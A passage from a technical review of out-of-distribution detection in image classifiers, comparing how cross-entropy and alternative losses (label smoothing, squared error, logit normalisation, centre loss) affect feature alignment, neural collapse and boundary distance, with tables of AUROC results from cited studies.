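| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

All values are AUROC percentages or percentage points. The published table gives the overlap on CIFAR-10 as 0.7, but the other figures and the average show that it should be 10.7.

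Softmax entropy lost an average of 4.2 points to extrapolation and 7.4 to overlap, but the split varied widely between datasets. Extrapolation accounted for most of the loss on the two simplest datasets, and overlap for most of it on the other three. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs, the loss from overlap was almost nine times the loss from extrapolation.

These shares depend on the quality of the density estimate. If the estimate misses part of the structure of the familiar features, the resulting errors count as overlap and inflate its share. But Pearce and colleagues tuned the density detector for the best AUROC, which may have made it look better than it would be on new data. The figure for extrapolation also includes errors caused by ambiguous familiar inputs, which are expected to lie near a boundary.

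In one of their examples of how overlap arises, they trained a network on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, and then gave it handwritten digits. The network consistently placed the digits with the boots in feature space and classified them as boots with high confidence. The digits evidently contained enough of whatever pattern the network used to recognise boots, and the training data had not required it to learn a pattern that would exclude digits.

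Pretraining can reduce the overlap by giving a network more varied features. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet separately on five datasets of satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and beans. With the other four datasets as unfamiliar inputs, softmax entropy reached an average AUROC of 99.5% and the density detector almost 100%. These datasets look very different from one another, so the test was easier than one with closely related classes. On NINCO, softmax confidence still had an average FPR95 of 58.9% across Müller and Hein's 44 models, many of them pretrained.

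### Short features or poor alignment

For natural images of new classes, the evidence suggests that features lie closer to the boundaries mainly because of poor alignment. Müller and Hein find that such images often have longer features than familiar ones in modern ImageNet networks, and greater length alone would move them away from the boundaries. In Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18, softmax confidence detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 91.9%, even though feature lengths in the last block hardly separated them from familiar ones. Liu and Qin's cosine score, which ignores length, also detected NINCO images better than the L1 norm did.

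Short features matter more for noise, blur, rotation and images from very different sources. Pearce and colleagues used small datasets and clearly different unfamiliar images, and their networks showed both effects together. Their histograms do not show how much each effect contributed to detection.

Kang and colleagues measured the size of the signal after multiplication by a layer's weights. This is small if the incoming feature is short or if it points in directions to which the weights barely respond, so their results are weaker evidence for short features than they seem. They also found that the share of each feature lying in the weights' strongest directions fell as the inputs became less familiar. So at least part of the shrinkage in later layers comes from poor alignment with the weights of earlier ones.

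The same distinction explains how an unfamiliar feature can be longer than a familiar one and still lie closer to a boundary. In the three-class example, suppose a familiar feature has length 2 and points along the weight vector of class 1. An unfamiliar feature has length 4, but its component along that weight vector has length 1, and the rest is perpendicular to all three weight vectors. The unfamiliar feature has a cosine of 0.25 with the weight vector of class 1 and lies 0.87 from every boundary of its region, while the familiar one lies 1.73 away. With the same cosine, the unfamiliar feature would need a length of 8 to lie as far from the boundaries as the familiar one.

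## Whether cross-entropy is the cause: other losses and altered training

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained with cross-entropy. To show that cross-entropy is what places familiar features far from the boundaries, one has to change the loss and see whether they still end up there. Two results count against a special role for cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive training also leaves unfamiliar features relatively closer to the boundaries, and predictions for shifted inputs drift towards the best constant guess under three different losses.

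### How other losses move a feature

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts each logit into its own probability, q_k = 1/(1 + exp(−s_k)), and sums −log q_y for the correct class and −log(1 − q_k) for every other class. Label smoothing keeps the softmax but takes a share α of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. Squared error sets a target value for each logit, here M for the correct class and 0 for the others, and penalises the squared differences.

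These losses are easy to compare when the last layer is a simplex frame with weight vectors of length 1 and no biases. Under each of them, a gradient descent step moves the feature by ηv, with v = Σ_j a_j w_j, where a_j is the strength with which the loss raises logit j (negative if it lowers it). Different weight vectors have a dot product of −1/(K−1), so the step changes the logit gap to rival k by

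Δg_k = η · K/(K−1) · (a_y − a_k)

The table gives a_y − a_k for each loss, along with its value in the three-class example for features that point along their class's weight vector. These features have logit gaps of 3 at length 2 and 6 at length 4. Label smoothing uses α = 0.1, and squared error uses M = 5.

| Loss | a_y − a_k | Length 2 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − p_y + p_k | 0.136 | 0.007 |
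| Binary cross-entropy | 1 − q_y + q_k | 0.388 | 0.137 |
| Label smoothing | 1 − α − p_y + p_k | 0.036 | −0.093 |
| Squared error | M − g_k | 2 | −1 |

The signs can be compared across all the losses, but the sizes cannot. Every loss pushes the shorter feature away from the boundaries. Cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy also push the longer one outwards, and would do so at any length. Label smoothing stops pushing when the gap reaches log(K(1−α)/α + 1), which is 3.3 for three classes and 4.5 for ten. Squared error stops when every gap equals M. Beyond these points, both losses pull the feature back towards the boundaries. All four losses therefore push features outwards near the boundary, but only a loss with no finite minimum can keep pushing them outwards indefinitely.

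Unlike binary cross-entropy, cross-entropy also stays the same when the same number is added to every logit. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) demonstrated this with 60 ResNet-18s trained on MNIST from different starting biases. Without a penalty on the biases, the cross-entropy networks ended with almost the same biases they started with. Before the biases were added, their logits settled near 5.64 for the correct class and −0.63 for the others. The ratio of the wrong logits to the correct one is about −1/9, as a simplex frame of ten vectors implies. Under binary cross-entropy, the biases always moved to a value between the correct and the wrong logits.

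### Collapse under other losses

Li and colleagues prove that binary cross-entropy leads to the same collapsed end state as cross-entropy does in the unconstrained-features model with equal class sizes. They cite earlier proofs of collapse for squared error, label smoothing and focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. Perfect alignment at the minimum is therefore not specific to cross-entropy.

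The losses differ more in how quickly they approach collapse. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the measures of collapse usually fell faster with binary cross-entropy than with cross-entropy during the first 20 of 100 epochs, though both losses brought them close to zero. On test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, binary cross-entropy gave more compact classes in 23 of 24 combinations of dataset, network, optimiser and data augmentation, and better-separated classes in 16.

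Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine objectives, some of which replace cross-entropy and some of which add a constraint to it. To measure class separation, they divided the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between features of the same class by the average over all pairs of features, then subtracted the result from 1. The index is 1 if the features of each class all point in one direction, and 0 if features of the same class are no more alike than features of random images.

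| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 |
| Dropout (randomly removes feature entries in training) | 77.5% | 0.461 |
| Logit normalisation (fixes the length of the logit vector) | 77.8% | 0.517 |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 77.7% | 0.572 |
| Penalty on the length of the logit vector | 77.7% | 0.601 |
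| Cosine softmax (uses cosines as logits) | 77.9% | 0.641 |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 |

Plain cross-entropy separated the classes least. Under squared error, features of the same class were on average 15.5% as far apart as random features, compared with 65.1% under cross-entropy. Training stopped at the epoch with the best held-out accuracy, before these networks reached the late phase that collapse theory describes. At that point, the cross-entropy networks classified 93.6% of their training images correctly. The table therefore shows how tightly each objective clusters features in ordinary training, not the arrangement they would eventually reach.

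Cross-entropy also sustained class separation less well than the other objectives during training. According to the appendix of *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, class separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 of 146 under cross-entropy and then fell. Under every other objective, it was highest at the last checkpoint. These curves come from one network per objective.

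The appendix also compares the weight vectors with the centred class means. When all the vectors in each set are joined into one long vector, its figures imply a cosine between the two of 0.54 for cross-entropy and 0.52 for both label smoothing and binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy with extra weight decay on the last layer reaches 0.84. Among these networks, changing the loss hardly affected alignment, but limiting the size of the last layer's weights increased it considerably. This agrees with the theory that cross-entropy aligns features with weights only when something limits the size of both.

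The same mechanism may explain why plain cross-entropy clusters features so loosely. Training can reduce the loss by making features or weights longer, so features need to align less closely with their class weights. Cosine softmax prevents this by dividing the cosines by a fixed temperature τ before applying cross-entropy. If a feature's cosine with its own class is 0.1 higher than with any other class, the logit gap is 10 at τ = 0.01 but only 1.25 at τ = 0.08. At the higher temperature, the feature has to turn further to reach the same loss. Kornblith and colleagues kept this loss formula and raised τ from 0.03 to 0.08, which increased class separation from 0.475 to 0.770 while accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%.

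Class separation does not involve the last layer, so it does not measure how far features are from a decision boundary. An objective that clusters features more tightly may also produce shorter feature vectors, which would be closer to the boundaries in absolute distance but farther from them relative to their length.

### Fixing the length of the logits

In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether growth in the length of the logit vector matters for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They found that under cross-entropy, the average length kept increasing during training, both for familiar CIFAR-10 images and for unfamiliar house numbers from SVHN. Their alternative loss divides the logit vector by its length and by a temperature τ before computing cross-entropy.

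With logit normalisation, lengthening a feature in a bias-free layer doesn't change the loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the feature, and a small step can only turn it. The temperature τ determines how low the loss can go. With ten classes and a logit vector of length 1, the correct logit can exceed all the other logits at once by at most 1.05, so the loss cannot fall below 1.42 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.04, the setting used for CIFAR-10, the same gap becomes 26.4 and the loss can come very close to zero.

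Wei and colleagues compared this method with cross-entropy and with a penalty on logit length, using a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lengths of the unnormalised logits, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, and the AUROC of softmax confidence, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Logit length, familiar | Logit length, unfamiliar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 91.55% |
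| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 73.27% |
| Logit normalisation | 1.48 | 0.49 | 96.91% |

Both alternatives made the logits much shorter, but only normalisation improved detection. Familiar logits were 3.0 times as long as unfamiliar ones after normalised training, compared with 1.2 times after cross-entropy and 1.1 times with the penalty. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 94.75% with cross-entropy to 94.69%. Unless the weight vectors also shrank, the familiar features ended up much closer to the boundaries in absolute terms than under cross-entropy. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can therefore grow even as familiar inputs move closer to the boundaries.

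Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that logit normalisation concentrated the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in a few dominant directions, which made some detectors work worse. They therefore divide the logits by the feature's average distance to the decision boundaries instead of by the length of the logit vector.

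This modified loss contains the boundary distance but does not necessarily reward a larger one. In a simplex frame without biases, all the differences w_y − w_k have the same length c, so the average distance is the average gap divided by c. Dividing each gap by that distance gives rescaled gaps that average c wherever a correctly classified feature lies in its class region, so moving the feature outwards along its own direction leaves the loss unchanged. The loss falls when the gaps become more equal, which favours features aligned with w_y, or when the weight vectors lengthen and c increases.

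On ImageNet, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs and used softmax confidence as the detector. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 | 82.43 | 84.86 |
| Logit normalisation | 67.50 | 81.73 | 94.57 | 89.30 | 90.75 |
| Division by boundary distance | 70.52 | 83.24 | 96.15 | 91.46 | 91.97 |

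Both modified losses improved detection on four of the datasets, by up to nine points. On SSB-hard, whose classes are the most similar to ImageNet's, cross-entropy still performed best.

Ding and colleagues also applied Liu and Qin's boundary ratio, the average boundary distance divided by the distance from the training mean, to ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that divides by boundary distance raised the ratio's average AUROC over three training runs from 90.6% to 91.9% on two datasets of images similar to CIFAR-10, and from 93.2% to 96.9% on four datasets of less similar images. Since the architecture and detector were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that cross-entropy does not maximize the contrast in relative boundary distance between familiar and unfamiliar features. The results do not show whether the familiar features moved away from the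 boundaries or the unfamiliar ones moved closer.

### Whether tighter clusters help detection

If the contrast comes from familiar features gathering around their class's weight vector, training that gathers them more tightly should make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, but the evidence on this is mixed.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested centre loss, which adds a penalty on each feature's distance from the centre of its class. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing, and the unfamiliar inputs were SVHN, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and random noise. The detector used a small network to combine the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, the highest cosine with a class mean, and the entropy of the prediction. This small network was trained on CIFAR-10 images, noise and a separate set of SVHN images.

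Centre loss made the clusters more compact, raising the ratio of the distances between classes to those within them from 2.5 to 7.5. But without it, the average AUROC was higher (94.83% versus 93.66%), while accuracy was lower (93.11% versus 93.40%). Ray concludes that centre loss harms detection, based on a single training run without it. Five runs with it gave average AUROCs between 92.09% and 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the 1.17-point difference could be due to chance.

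Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) reported better detection after scaling features to length 1, but two descriptions of their result disagree on whether collapse helped. Ray describes it as showing that the scaling makes collapse happen earlier and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as showing that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that the scaling partly repairs the damage.

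Yang, Kar and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of how collapse could do harm. They studied networks trained on images from a single visual domain, such as satellite photographs or microscope images of tissue. Every class shares the domain's general appearance, so it does not help predict the label, and training tends to discard the feature directions that represent it. An image from another domain may then have normal-looking features in the last layer.

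They illustrate this with a linear model. Each input is x = y·a + s, where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is a fixed direction and s is variation unrelated to the label. With a penalty on the weights, the best linear feature depends only on the input's component along a, so moving an input in any perpendicular direction changes neither its feature nor its distance to the boundary. Yang, Kar and colleagues use the two-class cross-entropy loss, but the argument would also work for squared error, because the discarded directions contain no information about the label under either loss.

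They measured the effect by computing the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions over which their variance is spread. In six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. The other two datasets, of rocks and household waste, had much more variation within each class, and their features varied along many more directions. When Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had been pretrained on varied images, the effective rank of its features fell during training and detection generally became worse.

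As a remedy, Yang, Kar and colleagues keep cross-entropy and add a second task. They compute features for each training image with DINOv2, a frozen model pretrained on varied images. They then remove the directions that separate the training classes and train the new network to predict what remains. The next table gives the average AUROC in percent over the eight datasets, for images from other domains and for unseen classes from the same domain. The alignment detector is Liu and Qin's.

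| Detector | Other domain, cross-entropy | Other domain, with second task | Same domain, cross-entropy | Same domain, with second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.21 | 95.57 | 72.35 | 77.57 |
| Alignment | 83.67 | 89.95 | 70.44 | 74.84 |
| Softmax confidence | 80.99 | 84.32 | 73.02 | 76.62 |

The second task improved all three detectors in both settings. It raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 data splits, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 on the satellite images. The alignment detector's gain suggests that features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can differ more in alignment when training keeps directions that classification doesn't need. Supervised contrastive training did not help in this setting and lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC on other domains to 85.85%.

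Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet results also suggest that information is lost when features form tight clusters. They froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its features for eight other datasets. Training objectives that separated the classes more gave worse results, with a rank correlation of −0.93. On a dataset of car models, the classifiers reached 60.3% accuracy with features from cross-entropy and 15.3% with features from squared error. A network that does not represent the differences between unfamiliar classes may also place their features among those of familiar classes, though Kornblith and colleagues did not test detection of unfamiliar classes.

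Part of the conflict probably comes from differences between the detectors. The Mahalanobis distance, unlike the distance to a boundary, depends on feature directions perpendicular to all the weight vectors. Training that removes these directions can therefore weaken a Mahalanobis detector without moving any feature relative to a boundary. Wei and colleagues found that logit normalisation improved four detectors, all of which depend on the network's output. Ding and colleagues found that logit normalisation compresses the features, which explains why other detectors may perform worse.

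The experiments also use different training data and unfamiliar inputs. The classes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cover many kinds of scene, so the directions that separate them also respond to many unfamiliar images. A single-domain dataset has only a few, specialised directions. Unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes are also difficult, as logit normalisation's loss of 4.6 points on SSB-hard shows. Tighter clusters seem most likely to help when unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in features that the classifier already uses.

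### Isolating the effect of the loss

Among the losses compared here, only cross-entropy and its smoothed version depend solely on the differences between logits. Cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy both push features outward indefinitely, and every loss with a collapsed minimum tends to cluster and align features. In ordinary ImageNet training, cross-entropy clustered features less than any of the eight alternatives. Cross-entropy is therefore probably not necessary for the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but these comparisons do not measure how much of the contrast it causes.

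The two closest experiments each lack a relevant measurement. Kornblith and colleagues followed nine objectives through training but measured class separation, not boundary distance. Ding and colleagues compared the boundary ratio under two losses, but only at the end of training.

A direct test would train the same network with different losses, keeping the initial weights, data, optimiser and number of epochs the same. At regular intervals it would record the nearest and average boundary distances of training images, new in-distribution images and several kinds of out-of-distribution image. Because raw distances are not comparable between networks, it would also record feature lengths and the lengths of the differences between weight vectors. Each loss would need several runs, since Ray's five runs differed by as much as 2.4 points in AUROC.

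Squared error and label smoothing would be the most informative alternatives, because they stop pushing once the gap reaches a finite size. If the unending push causes the difference in relative boundary distance, that difference should keep growing late in training under cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy, and level off under the other two. If learning to separate the classes is enough to cause it, the difference should appear under all four losses at about the time the network learns to classify the training images.
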